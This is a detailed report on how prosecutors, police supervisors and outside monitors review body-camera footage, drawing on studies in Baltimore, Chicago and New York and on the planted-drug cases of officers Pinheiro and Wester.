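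### Which cases does footage change?

Prosecutors could better choose which footage to watch if they knew in which cases it makes a difference. In *The prosecutor's cut*, Petersen, Galvin and colleagues (2026) examined 29,923 cases that the Baltimore City State's Attorney's Office prosecuted between 2016 and 2022, some with body-camera footage and some without.

Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because police are more likely to have footage of a street arrest than of a fraud investigation, and the two kinds of case end differently for many reasons besides the footage. The study therefore used covariate balancing propensity score weighting. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a case has footage, given characteristics such as the type of offence. In the simplest form of weighting, a case with footage and a score of *p* counts 1/*p* times, and a case without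 footage counts 1/(1 − *p*) times.

Suppose 80 of 100 drug arrests have footage, and 10 of 100 frauds do. Each drug arrest with footage counts 1.25 times and each one without it five times, while each fraud with footage counts ten times and each one without it about 1.1 times. The cases with footage and the cases without it then each count as 100 drug arrests and 100 frauds, so the type of offence can't explain a difference in outcomes between the two groups. Older methods estimate the scores first and then check whether the groups match, whereas the covariate balancing method chooses scores that make them match.

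After weighting, footage affected how often prosecutors dropped charges and how often defendants pleaded guilty, shortened cases, and changed the prison sentences that followed guilty pleas. The effects were strongest for burglaries, domestic cases, crimes against police officers, and on-view arrests, in which an officer sees the offence and arrests the person without a warrant, according to the American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes*. The society's press release gives no sizes for these effects and does not specify whether footage made prosecutors more or less likely to drop a case. An office can use the results to decide which footage to review first, but would need the effect sizes to work out how many reviewers to hire.

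Weighting can balance only the factors recorded in the data. A prosecutor's file may not show how convincing a witness was, or why an officer failed to switch on a camera. Baltimore began using cameras in May 2016, so cases without footage probably come disproportionately from the early years, before the pandemic and many changes in the office. The study also covers only the circuit court, which handles mostly serious felonies, so its findings don't show whether prosecutors should watch the video of a shoplifting arrest. Its cases average about 4,300 a year, roughly a tenth of the 40,000 that Bates said his office handled.

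### Where an hour of viewing pays

The pattern makes sense for on-view arrests. The main evidence is often the officer's account of a few minutes that the camera may also have recorded, so the video can confirm or undo the case. When police arrest someone on a warrant, they have usually gathered the evidence beforehand, and the camera records only the arrest. In domestic cases the video shows injuries and preserves first statements that a victim may later withdraw, as a paralegal in Anne Arundel pointed out. In crimes against officers, the victim was wearing the camera. The reason for watching burglary footage is less obvious, though it may show what a suspect was carrying or how a witness identified the suspect.

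A prosecutor with a spare hour might therefore review footage of an on-view drug arrest before footage of a warrant arrest for a similar offence. But the study measured whether footage was available, not whether the prosecutor watched it. Some of the effect may come from defence lawyers who watched the video, or from defendants who pleaded guilty because they knew it existed. A large effect for one type of case also doesn't show that a third or fourth hour of viewing helps, since the first officer's recording may account for most of the effect.

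For *The usage and utility of body-worn camera footage in courts*, Petersen, Papy and colleagues surveyed prosecutors in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2019. Their results suggest that slow transfer made video less useful for charging decisions, while poor picture or sound quality made it less useful at several stages. Prosecutors who found footage less useful may also have used it less in court. Slow transfer may matter most in on-view arrests, because prosecutors decide whether to charge soon after the arrest and may have little besides the officer's word.

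### Outcomes, fairness and favourable evidence

A change in outcomes could be good or bad. If footage leads to more guilty pleas, guilty defendants may be recognizing that the evidence is strong, or prosecutors may be using ambiguous clips to press frightened defendants. If it leads prosecutors to drop more cases, they may be sparing innocent people or giving up on victims whose video was unclear. As with New York's dismissals, finding out which would require reading the case files.

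Some research comes closer to measuring fairness by comparing groups of defendants. *Body-Worn Cameras, Prosecutors, and Racial Differences in Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Miron, 2026) summarises a North Carolina study which found that introducing cameras reduced incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5 per cent. Prosecutors with more exposure to cameras also became more likely to attribute racial disparities to bias, which suggests that they had previously trusted police reports too much. However, average outcomes can improve even when prosecutors miss a recording that would have cleared a particular defendant.

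Outcome data are weakest at showing missed exculpatory evidence. Suppose a bystander on the fourth officer's recording says that police have the wrong man, but nobody watches the recording and the defendant pleads guilty. In the data, the case looks like any other with footage and a plea. A triage rule that skips such evidence will therefore look no worse than one that finds it.

An office could check its rules by having someone watch a random sample of the footage it skipped and count the evidence that favoured the defendant. Westchester's Event Sheets would make that fairly easy. In its grant application, the Westchester office planned to count videos and hours reviewed, events that needed redaction, and police conduct referred for investigation or correction, but it did not list evidence that helped the accused.

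## Planted drugs on video in Baltimore and Florida

A random check of unwatched footage could turn up police misconduct as well as overlooked witnesses. In Baltimore in 2017 and in rural Jackson County, Florida, in 2018, prosecutors were pursuing drug possession cases while the police already had video that cast serious doubt on how officers had found the drugs. In both places, the cases began to fail once somebody watched the relevant recording closely. By then, some of the defendants had spent months in jail.

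### Thirty silent seconds

The Baltimore case depended on the rolling buffer in the city's cameras, which saved 30 seconds of silent video from before the officer started recording. While the camera was switched on, it filmed continuously into temporary memory and overwrote older footage until the officer pressed the button twice to record. Holding the button down for about four seconds ended the recording and returned the camera to buffering. Officers tend to press the button only after something has started to happen, so the buffer often saves the event that prompted them. It also saves footage that an officer who has forgotten about the buffer thinks nobody will see.

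On 24 January 2017, Officer Richard Pinheiro was working with a drug unit watching an alley in south-west Baltimore. Judge Reed's 2020 appeal decision in *Richard Pinheiro v. State of Maryland* gives the fullest account of what followed. A covert officer saw what looked like drug sales, and the unit stopped a suspected buyer and found drugs in the buyer's car. Officers then searched the alley with their cameras recording, found a knotted bag of 22 capsules of suspected heroin, left and switched their cameras off. Pinheiro thought there were more drugs and went back alone. He came out with a second bag, and only then realised that his camera was not recording.

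Pinheiro walked back into the alley, put the bag in a red can, hid the can under some debris near where he said he had found the drugs, and walked out. Then he started his camera, said he was going to check the alley and went in again. Seconds later he picked up the can, pulled out the bag and held the drugs up to the camera. Another officer laughed in the background. The saved file opened with silent footage from before he started the camera, which showed him hiding the bag. He uploaded the file to Evidence.com at the end of his shift without a note, and a man later faced charges of possessing the drugs.

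Pinheiro could have avoided all this by explaining on camera or in writing why he had failed to record, as department policy required. He had attended the training in August 2016. When a prosecutor asked him to explain the video, he said "they ding us for holidays" for forgetting to switch the camera on. The penalty, which was supposed to make officers record more, gave him a motive to fake a recording.

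### Who noticed first

Judge Reed wrote in the opinion, without giving a date, that the prosecutor assigned to the case received the footage for review, saw that it appeared to show staging and confronted Pinheiro. Baltimore's public defenders released the video in July 2017, according to WVTF's *Baltimore Police Officer Indicted On Charges Of Misconduct, Fabricating Evidence* (2018). The accused man was due to stand trial that month and had almost pleaded guilty before the video surfaced, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Baltimore Cop Who Was Caught On Video Apparently Planting Drugs*.

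It seems likely that a defence lawyer noticed the staging first, because a prosecutor who had noticed it soon after the arrest would probably not have let the case run until July. The court's account of the facts, however, does not mention the public defenders. If the defendant had accepted the plea, his lawyer would have had little reason to reopen the file.

The man spent six months in jail, according to PINAC News, a website that campaigns for the right to film the police. That fits the time between the January arrest and the July trial date, but the court's account doesn't include the length of his detention.

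Baltimore's public defenders have since used the case in training. In *Detecting and Discovering Misconduct Through Surveillance*, an outline for defence lawyers, Debbie Katz Levi tells them to watch body-camera footage in full, citing the 30 seconds in Pinheiro's case.

### A false video of a possibly real find

A grand jury indicted Pinheiro in January 2018 for fabricating physical evidence and misconduct in office. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had brought the drugs to the alley. Pinheiro said he had found them there and only re-enacted the discovery. A judge convicted him on both counts after a trial without a jury. He received a three-year sentence, with all but time served suspended.

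Maryland's appeals courts had never interpreted the law on fabricating physical evidence, and Pinheiro challenged nearly every part of it. He argued that a digital recording is not physical evidence and that his re-enactment was a truthful record of the search. The appeals court held that the law covers evidence other than testimony, including video. It noted that Pinheiro had admitted he could not have put the bag back exactly where he found it, and that the video's time stamp was misleading about when he found the drugs. He knew that a prosecutor would receive the upload and that the drugs could help convict the accused man. The court upheld both convictions.

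A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union had made a similar argument soon after the video came out, telling The Intercept (2017) that even if the officers' story was true, recreating the search for the camera was "also called lying".

Baltimore prosecutors did not treat every re-enactment as a crime. In June 2017 another officer waded through poison ivy to find a suspect's drugs, realised he had not been recording and re-enacted the find on camera. Prosecutors cleared three officers over that incident on the day they announced the case against Pinheiro, according to Baltimore Fishbowl.

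After Pinheiro's conviction, prosecutors dropped other cases that relied on his work and said they would never call him as a witness again. He was still on the force, in a desk job, when BET published *Baltimore Police Officer Remains On Force Despite Fabricating Drug Evidence*.

Whether Pinheiro had planted the drugs or re-enacted finding them mattered a great deal to him but less to the man in jail, because the only recording of the second bag's discovery was staged either way. If Pinheiro really had found the bag earlier, he was alone with his camera off when he did.

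### A deputy's videos and his reports

Christina Pumphrey became a junior prosecutor in Florida in May 2018, in an office that covered Jackson County. She reviewed the evidence in drug arrests before the office filed charges. In The Appeal's *Floridians Are Suing a Cop Fired for Planting Drugs in Their Vehicles*, she said that one sheriff's deputy, Zachary Wester, seemed to be on half of her cases, though she admitted she was exaggerating.

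She compared Wester's videos with his affidavits, the sworn reports that justified each arrest. Some of the searches looked unlawful to her, and the affidavits did not always match the videos. The drivers did not seem like people who knew they had been caught, and they kept asking what he meant. When the sheriff's internal affairs investigators heard that she was looking into Wester, they asked for more information. She sent them several videos and explained what to look for. Within weeks the sheriff's office had taken him off the road and asked the Florida Department of Law Enforcement to investigate.

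Pumphrey kept pulling videos of Wester's earlier arrests, including closed cases that other lawyers in her office had handled. In August she reached the video of his stop of Teresa Odom on 15 February 2018. He told Odom that her brake lights were faulty and that a drug dog was on its way, then asked whether she would agree to a search instead. About five minutes into the stop, he was searching her vehicle with what looked like a small bag in his left hand, according to News4Jax. The video does not show how the bag got from his hand to the seat. Wester had reported finding methamphetamine.

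The sheriff's office fired Wester in early September. State investigators showed the footage to Glenn Hess, the elected state attorney, who told the Tallahassee Democrat that it made him do "things that state attorneys usually don't do". Charges had been dropped in at least 48 cases by the time Jeff Burlew reported the interview, and in 119 by the end of the month. Hess's office was reviewing 263 cases, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSVN. Prosecutors elsewhere in the Panhandle began checking arrests from Liberty County, where Wester had worked for nine months before moving to Jackson County, the Chicago Sun-Times reported.

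Others besides Pumphrey helped expose Wester. In the appeal decision *Wester v. State of Florida*, Judge Thomas (2024) credits an internal affairs inquiry into Wester's habit of switching off his camera during stops. WUFT (2024) reports that the inquiry began after defendants complained about the camera. This is compatible with The Appeal's account, since internal affairs may already have had the complaints when it asked Pumphrey for videos. But that account relies heavily on her recollection, and the defendants probably deserve more credit than it gives them. Investigators later found marijuana, methamphetamine residue, prescription pills and a syringe in Wester's patrol car.

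Finding the evidence did not immediately help the people Wester had arrested. More than 100 of them were still in jail or on bond when the sheriff's office took him off the road, and Pumphrey said her superiors told her not to dismiss their cases. After she flagged the Odom video, she said, the chief assistant state attorney, Larry Basford, shouted at her over the phone for looking through old recordings. She resigned the next day. Basford did not respond to The Appeal's questions about the call.

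### Twelve stops, three convictions

State agents arrested Wester in July 2019. They believed he had got around the sheriff's camera policy and tailored his recordings to hide what he was doing. According to a statement from the Florida Department of Law Enforcement (FDLE), the agents analysed more than 1,300 minutes of video and spent over 1,400 working hours on the case. One person could watch that video, about 22 hours of it, in three days, so most of the working hours must have gone on other work such as interviews and records.

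Prosecutors charged Wester with 67 counts arising from 12 traffic stops. In May 2021 a jury found him guilty on 19 counts, including racketeering, official misconduct, perjury, fabricating evidence and false imprisonment. The convictions concerned three of the 12 motorists, according to WFSU's *Former Jackson County Sheriff Accused Of Planting Drugs Found Guilty* (2021). Jurors watched the footage of Odom's stop, in which the bag is visible. The other cases may have been harder to prove if Wester had switched off his camera during the alleged planting.

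The judge sentenced Wester to 12 years, 6 months and 8 days. In 2024 the appeals court threw out his racketeering conviction because the law requires at least two people to use an organisation for a criminal purpose, and everybody agreed that he had acted alone. The five-year racketeering sentence ran alongside the others, so removing it does not by itself shorten his time in prison, but the court ordered a new sentencing.

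The state appealed. WFSU's *Florida's high court weighs RICO charge against an ex- Jackson deputy* (2026) covers the March 2026 hearing, where the state's lawyer argued that the people who jailed and prosecuted the drivers had been working with Wester without knowing it. Whether or not that amounts to racketeering, it fairly describes what happens when a prosecutor's office accepts a false report. Hall Approved, a free archive of court decisions, listed no ruling in the case as of 25 June.

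### Guilty pleas with the video on file

Wester stopped Derek Benefield for swerving in Jackson County in October 2017. Wester said he smelled marijuana, searched the car and reported finding marijuana and methamphetamine. Benefield insisted the drugs weren't his. He was seven months into a one-year jail sentence when prosecutors dropped his case. A judge also cancelled the sentences of at least eight people in state prisons and other facilities.

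Nearly all convictions for drug possession come from guilty pleas, so most of these people had probably pleaded guilty. Burlew could not establish how many of Wester's stops were on video. But Pumphrey found recordings in closed cases, so in some of them the video existed while the defendant was deciding how to plead.

Florida prosecutors reviewed 225 cases involving three officers whom the Tampa police had fired, and cancelled 17 convictions, according to Florida Politics. All 17 defendants had pleaded guilty, mostly to charges such as possessing drugs or carrying a concealed firearm. None of the cases had a victim who could have disputed the officer's account.

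An innocent person has reasons to plead guilty in such a case. Many of those Wester arrested had earlier drug charges, and a jury would have had to choose between their word and a deputy's. Waiting for trial could also be worse than taking the plea. Pumphrey said some people sat in jail for six months without bond, while others paid for their release, supervision and urine tests. Darrell Watkins, who later sued, paid a $5,100 bond after Wester claimed to find 26.4 grams of methamphetamine in his car. He missed six days of work at a tax preparation service in its busiest season, and his employer then let him go for the year.

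Pumphrey also blamed her office's habits. She said it sent voters postcards with its conviction statistics, which gave prosecutors a reason to offer a misdemeanour plea instead of dismissing a weak case. A prosecutor who makes that offer early, based on the written report, may never need to watch the video. Once the defendant accepts, no deadline requires either side to watch it.

### Why viewers miss it

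A lawyer usually reads the police report first, and it shapes what the lawyer looks for in the video. Chelsea Seger, of Baltimore's review unit, told The Real News that ten years earlier prosecutors had only the officer's written statement. Now they also have video, but the report takes minutes to read and gives the moment when the officer found the drugs. Checking that moment in Pinheiro's video would have confirmed his story, because it shows him picking up the can with the bag inside.

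Knowing the defendants can make this worse. Pumphrey recognised names in her caseload from around town, and said it was easy to see one and think, "I know he's guilty." In a drug case the accused's denial rarely changes anyone's mind, because guilty defendants also deny the charge.

The important seconds also come where a busy viewer has no reason to slow down. Pinheiro's were at the start, before the sound came on. They look uneventful and last 15 seconds at double speed. Odom's came during the search, before the find the report described. A lawyer who jumped straight to the review unit's marker for recovered evidence would have skipped the silent opening of Pinheiro's video.

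Some viewers may watch the relevant footage without understanding it. On 17 April 2018, Wester's camera recorded a roadside drug test during his stop of Steve Vann. He appears to lie about the result, according to Reason's *Watch a Florida Cop Botch a Drug Field Test on Video*, and Vann faced methamphetamine charges until the 2018 review. The whole scene was visible, but a lawyer would have needed to know how to read the test to see what was wrong.

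Often the clue is a missing recording. Levi advises defence lawyers to insist on seeing video of every important fact the prosecution alleges, and to treat a fact as disputed if it isn't on camera. If the police say an officer had no camera, she suggests demanding the audit logs, which record what the equipment did, along with training records and any reprimands for failing to record. A lawyer can compare a log with a police report much faster than they can watch all the footage. In Wester's case, the drivers had complained about the gaps in the recordings.

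Wester's stops also looked more suspicious together than individually. A single driver who seems baffled by a bag of methamphetamine could be pretending. New drug arrests came to Pumphrey's desk, so she repeatedly saw the same deputy make the same kind of minor traffic stop and get the same reaction. Defence lawyers who each represented one or two of the drivers he arrested could not easily have noticed this pattern. Police supervisors could have, since they see all of an officer's arrests, and so could a prosecutor's office that counted drug arrests by officer.

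### How often does this happen?

The Baltimore and Jackson County cases show that lawyers miss footage of planted drugs, but not how often. Even for Wester's own cases, the estimated rate of planting depends on which cases are counted. Prosecutors dropped 119 of the 263 cases they reviewed, or 45 per cent. They charged him over 12 stops, about 5 per cent, and the jury convicted him over three, about 1 per cent. The dropped cases probably overstate how often he planted drugs, because prosecutors also had to drop honest arrests that relied on his testimony, which nobody would believe. Convictions probably understate it, since a jury acquits when it has a reasonable doubt.

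Tampa's 17 out of 225 comes to about 8 per cent, but that review covered only officers already under suspicion. Both rates come from samples likely to overstate misconduct among police in general. The known cases are also unrepresentative because they depend on officers' mistakes. Pinheiro forgot about the buffer, and Wester let his camera film his hand. The public would probably never hear of a case involving a more careful officer.

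To measure the rate, someone independent would have to draw a random sample of closed possession cases, including those that ended in a plea, and compare the video with the report in each. If one case in a thousand contained a scene like Odom's, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 300 cases would show only that the rate was probably below one in a hundred.

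Watching all the footage in 3,000 cases would take about 11,500 hours at Milwaukee's average of 3.83 hours per case. That is a year's work for eight lawyers, based on Virginia's time study. Reviewers could instead watch only the finding officer's recording, from its first silent frame to the discovery of the drugs. If that took 15 minutes a case, one person could finish in about six months. The count of planted-drug cases would still be a minimum, because the footage can't show what an officer did with the camera off.

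## Police departments' own review in Chicago, Minneapolis and New York

Police supervisors have access to far more footage than any lawyer, including recordings of the many encounters that never become criminal cases. Departments generally expect them to watch the footage when an officer has used force or someone has complained. Internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers, handles the more serious complaints. In Chicago, supervisors also use footage to monitor officers with performance problems and to check the grounds for arrests.

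All of these reviews start after someone reports something. Some departments add random review, which requires supervisors to watch a small, randomly chosen share of officers' recordings and could reveal misconduct that nobody reported.

### Chicago's daily video

By December 2017 Chicago had given cameras to more than 7,000 officers, then the largest number in the country. That January the US Justice Department had criticised the city's police for having no policy on when supervisors should review recordings. In June the police department told the lieutenant in charge of each shift in each district to watch one randomly selected recording per shift. The lieutenant had to check whether the officers had followed policy or needed more training, and whether the recording had a dispatcher's event number. With three shifts a day, each district had to complete 90 reviews in a 30-day month.

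In its *Evaluation of the Chicago Police Department’s Random Reviews of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2019), the Chicago Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, checked the seven districts that had used cameras longest. Only three reported how many reviews they had done, and only one did so for all five months.

| District | Nov 2017 | Dec 2017 | Jan 2018 | Feb 2018 | Mar 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
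| Reviews required | 90 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 93 |
| Shakespeare | 69 | 75 | 81 | 78 | 82 |
| Austin (on Chicago's West Side) | not given | not given | not given | 83 | 92 |
| Deering | not given | not given | not given | 51 | 36 |

The Shakespeare district did 85 per cent of its reviews over the five months, and the Deering district did about half in the two months it reported. Some other districts stated or implied that they had done all of theirs. The inspector general's staff took the counts from the police without verifying them, so they could not tell whether the police had skipped the missing reviews or had done them without recording them.

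The department's compliance checks were less reliable than its counts. Its Inspections Division expected 84 reviews per district every 28 days and sometimes applied that number to whole months. For March 2018 it listed three of the city's 22 districts as compliant. Two of them had reported 82 and 80 reviews, too few even by the division's standard. Austin had reported 92 but was not listed. The committee meant to oversee the camera programme did not meet in the second half of 2017. One member said the department did not yet want to discipline lieutenants for skipping reviews because the programme was still new.

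The reviews were not random either. Lieutenants told the inspector general's staff that they first picked an officer whose videos they had not watched recently and then chose one of that officer's recordings. They tended to choose shorter ones when they were busy. One said that an officer's reputation might also matter, because a video of someone who generally follows the rules takes less time to review. These shortcuts are understandable, but they make lieutenants less likely to review long, complicated incidents and the officers most likely to cause trouble.

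Lieutenants could also choose only from existing recordings, so an officer who never switched the camera on escaped the review, although one of its purposes was to check that officers used their cameras.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up* (2021) reported that the police department still had no standard way to select videos. The department had tested Axon software that picked a random recording for each lieutenant, then decided it could not afford the software and hired another company to build a substitute. A training bulletin repeated the rule without explaining how to choose a video at random. The oversight committee, which was supposed to meet every quarter, had met four times in 19 months.

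By then the police were under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, which separately required random audits of footage. In April 2021 the independent team monitoring the decree reported concern that supervisors' random audits had "reached a standstill".

The department had one easy way to look for missing recordings. A weekly report listed the days each officer had worked and the number and length of the videos they had uploaded, so a commander could spot an officer who had worked 20 days and recorded almost nothing. But the department did not give the inspector general's staff any written policy on how commanders should use the report.

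### Three videos in 720

Even perfect compliance would leave random review with a mathematical problem. Suppose an officer records 720 videos a year, three of which show misconduct, and a supervisor watches 24 chosen at random, or two a month. The supervisor leaves 696 videos unwatched. The chance that all three of the important ones are among them is:

696/720 × 695/719 × 694/718 ≈ 0.903

The chance of picking at least one of the three is therefore 9.7 per cent. The chance of detecting the misconduct can be no higher, because the supervisor must also recognise and report it. If the officer behaved the same way for five years and the reviews continued, the chance of picking at least one would rise to about 40 per cent.

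Chicago's rule required reviewing far fewer than two videos a month per officer. One review per shift in each of 22 districts comes to about 24,000 a year, or between three and four for each of the 7,000 officers with cameras. At that rate, the chance of picking one of the three videos in a year is about 1.4 per cent.

To have an even chance, the supervisor would have to watch about 150 of the 720 videos. If they averaged just under ten minutes, as police videos did in Baltimore County, that would take about 24 hours per officer per year. For 7,000 officers, that is about 170,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 80 to 95 full-time reviewers. Some departments hope to avoid this workload by using software that scores every recording.

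Random review is much better at catching habits. If an officer starts the camera late in a fifth of videos, a random sample of 24 will almost certainly include at least one late start, and about five on average. A few examples are enough to justify talking to the officer about the rule. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also suggested that officers may behave better if they know a lieutenant might watch any recording. That seems plausible, but the office did not measure it, and officers may realize how small that chance is.

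A small sample can also show how often officers across a whole department break a rule. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many videos reviewers watch, so a random sample of 400 gives a percentage accurate to within about five points whether the archive holds 50,000 recordings or five million. Videos in which the officer did everything right also contribute to the estimate, though they don't help a supervisor who is searching for three particular recordings.

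### Chauvin's arrests in 2017

Because random review rarely finds serious misconduct, departments depend on supervisors to deal with the incidents they learn about. Minneapolis had two such incidents in 2017, both involving Derek Chauvin, the officer who murdered George Floyd in May 2020 by kneeling on his neck.

On 25 June 2017 Chauvin arrested Zoya Code after a dispute with her mother. Body cameras recorded him kneeling on her neck after she was handcuffed, for more than four minutes according to her later lawsuit. On 4 September he answered a call from the mother of John Pope, who was 14. He hit the boy on the head with a flashlight and knelt on his neck and upper back for more than 15 minutes. In a federal guilty plea in December 2021, Chauvin admitted the assault and admitted kneeling on Pope while the boy was handcuffed and not resisting.

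The department let Chauvin keep his job, and he later trained new officers. State prosecutors reviewed his earlier uses of force only after Floyd's death, and they described the Pope video in a court filing in November 2020. Code and Pope sued in 2022. In April 2023 the city settled both cases for almost $9 million, and the public first saw the footage, which the city had held for more than five years.

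It is harder to establish who watched the videos in 2017. Code's lawsuit alleged that a sergeant who came to the scene approved the force. The city settled, so no trial tested that claim, and a sergeant can approve force at the scene without playing a recording. If nobody in the chain of command watched all of the Pope video, part of the problem was that supervisors watched too little footage.

The review backlog was probably the smaller part of the failure in Minneapolis. Other officers watched Derek Chauvin use force in both 2017 arrests and did not stop him. Supervisors had a clear reason to open the recordings, and watching every camera's view of both arrests would have taken only a few hours. When the city settled, Mayor Jacob Frey said that George Floyd would not have been murdered if police supervisors had done the right thing. Nobody can be certain of that, but if the department had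 fired Chauvin in 2017, he would not have been on duty at Floyd's arrest.

A supervisor who did watch might also have found a reason to approve. Minneapolis still allowed some neck restraints in 2017 when a person was resisting, and viewers often disagree about what counts as resistance. When the news network TheGrio sent the same videos of police force to ten experts, they disagreed even on whether the person had obeyed the officers, according to The Marshall Project's *What Bodycams Tell Us About the Challenges of Policing the Police*. However, such doubt is hard to justify when an officer kneels on a handcuffed child for 15 minutes. More random reviews would have made little difference if the reviewers had agreed with the officers who stood by.

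### New York's unreported stops

In New York City, a court has people outside the police department watch the footage. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that the department's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution and ordered officers to complete a report for every Terry stop, in which the person is not free to leave. Under the 1968 Supreme Court case that gave these stops their name, officers must have reasonable suspicion of a crime. The court also appointed a monitor, a position now held by the lawyer Mylan Denerstein.

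An officer who stops somebody unlawfully can hide it by not filing a report. The department tried to find such stops by checking radio traffic and arrest records, but neither method worked well. Denerstein's team uses body-camera footage instead. Officers label each recording of an investigative encounter as Level 1 for a simple request for information, Level 2 if the officer has some suspicion but the person may still walk away, or Level 3 for a Terry stop. Level 4 covers arrests and summonses.

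The team watched 900 of these recordings from 2023, out of about 4.7 million. *Twenty-Second Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2024) gives the results by label.

| Officer's label | Videos in 2023 | Watched | Actually Terry stops | Stops with a report | Videos that each watched video represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,923,556 | 200 | 2 | 1 | about 19,600 |
| Level 2 | 19,767 | 400 | 52 | 9 | about 50 |
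| Level 3 | 27,985 | 100 | 64 | 62 | about 280 |
| No label | 756,328 | 200 | 7 | 2 | about 3,800 |

Officers had filed reports for 74 of the 125 stops, or 59 per cent, down from 69 per cent in 2022. They almost always filed a report when they labelled the video as a stop, but did so about one time in six when they labelled it as Level 2. Some officers who chose Level 2 may have thought the person was free to leave, and others may have wanted to avoid the paperwork. The monitor's team could not always tell which. It sent its findings to the department, whose lawyers agreed that more than nine in ten of the encounters were Terry stops.

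The team watched many more Level 2 videos than a simple random sample would have included, because it expected to find hidden stops there. This makes the search efficient, but 59 per cent is the rate in the sample, not in the city. Estimating the citywide rate requires weighting each video by the number of videos it represents.

Most of the uncertainty then comes from the Level 1 videos. Two of the 200 videos showed stops, and that 1 per cent rate would mean almost 40,000 videos of stops across the whole category. But with only two examples, the true number could plausibly be between about 5,000 and 140,000. Several officers usually record the same encounter, so there would be far fewer stops than videos. Denerstein's illustration assumed five officers at each stop and produced about 13,000 additional stops from the Level 1 and unlabelled groups together, most of them unreported.

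The monitor's corrected thirty-third report, published on 6 October 2026, uses this kind of weighting. According to a summary on the NYPD Monitor's website, officers failed to report 26 per cent of the stops in the 2025 sample. The weighted estimate is 18 per cent, or more than 5,500 unreported stops across the city, which implies about 30,000 stops in total. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* gives a much higher figure, probably from the uncorrected version. A correction that large would be unsurprising, since a few Level 1 videos can change the total by thousands. On the weighted measure, the share of stops with a report rose from 60 per cent in 2022 to 82 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

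The quarterly figures are less reliable. Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, puts unreported stops at 18 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, down from 27 per cent a year earlier. The weighted estimate for the year is also 18 per cent, but the quarterly figure is unweighted and is based on seven missing reports among 38 stops. With so few stops, the real rate for that mix of videos could be below 10 per cent or above 30. The longer trend is more convincing, since the rate was between 37 and 47 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024 and no higher than 31 per cent in any quarter of 2025.

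*An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), by ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, found that officers had filed no report for 23 per cent of the people stopped in encounters that the officers themselves had labelled as stops. The monitor's team had found almost no such gap. The difference may be partly because the institute counted people, while the monitor's team counted videos. If officers stop three friends and file one report, the video counts as having a report, but two of the friends have none.

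None of these audits can count stops that no camera recorded. Denerstein wrote in 2024 that there was no practical way to estimate how many there were.

### Supervisors who approve almost everything

The monitor's team also checks whether the stops that officers did report were lawful. In the last quarter of 2025 it examined 405 of them, and Denerstein compared its conclusions with those of three groups inside the police department.

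| Who judged | Stops unlawful | Frisks unlawful | Searches unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's team | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Department's Quality Assurance Section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Precincts and other commands, checking themselves | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Officers' direct supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The four groups did not all review the same stops, and lawyers can disagree about a borderline frisk. But direct supervisors were the most lenient group in every column, and Denerstein found no appreciable improvement over time. The supervisors may have relied on the officer's written reason for the stop without checking the video, or they may have watched it and seen nothing wrong. The percentages fit either explanation. A department would need to give supervisors time to watch the video and a rule requiring it in the first case, and training or consequences in the second.

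New York also has evidence of weak consequences for officers. In late 2024 the patrol bureau watched numerous videos from southern Brooklyn before a compliance meeting and found that officers had skipped stop reports and consent forms for searches, according to the NYPD Monitor (2026). So department staff can find these violations when they look for them, but the NYPD Monitor (2025) described "minimal to no discipline" for unconstitutional stops and searches. In 2020 a court ordered an early-warning system to identify officers who repeatedly broke the rules, but the monitor concluded that it was not changing their behaviour.

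The New York Police Department also did not audit stops by its Community Response Teams between 2023 and March 2026, in violation of court orders, Amsterdam News (2026) reported. These teams are among the specialised units that the monitor examined separately. In 2025, 83 per cent of the specialised units' stops were lawful, compared with 94 per cent for other officers. Only 62 per cent of the units' searches were lawful.

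Footage from an unlawful stop is also unlikely to reach a lawyer. In the monitor's sample, 38 per cent of lawful stops ended in an arrest, but only 5 per cent of unlawful ones did. New York's discovery law gives defendants the footage, but most people stopped unlawfully never become defendants. If they don't complain, the only people likely to watch the video are the supervisor and, in a tiny share of cases, an auditor.

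In October 2025 the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) recommended extending this kind of audit to the use of force. The comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, wanted the department to watch footage from a sample of Level 2 and Level 3 encounters and check whether officers had used force and, if so, had filed the required report. The department said only that it would consider this. It agreed that officers should report every use of force and said that this was already its practice, but without the sample it has no good way to know whether officers are doing so.

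### Access for outside investigators

People can complain about New York's police to the Civilian Complaint Review Board, a city agency separate from the department. In the ten years before most officers wore cameras, the board could not identify about a fifth of the officers involved in its cases, according to Newsday. The board says footage has greatly improved its investigations and reduced the number it closes because it cannot establish what happened.

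The board's investigators cannot open the department's archive themselves, though. They have to request video from the police through what The Marshall Project called a "maze of bureaucracy" in December 2023. Requests are routine enough that the Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2025) has a section for them. The department under investigation is therefore in charge of finding the evidence. Footage of an unreported stop is harder to find because no stop report connects the complainant's name with a recording, and the complainant may remember only a street corner and an approximate time.

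Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability can open body-camera footage directly, which few oversight agencies in the country can do. It received that access after public anger over the police killing of 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in 2014. Its investigators do not have to wait for the police department to send footage, or risk that someone there will miss a file or withhold it. They still need a reason to open a recording, usually a complaint or a serious incident, and staff to watch it. New York's board announced in late 2023 that it was suspending several categories of investigation because of budget cuts.

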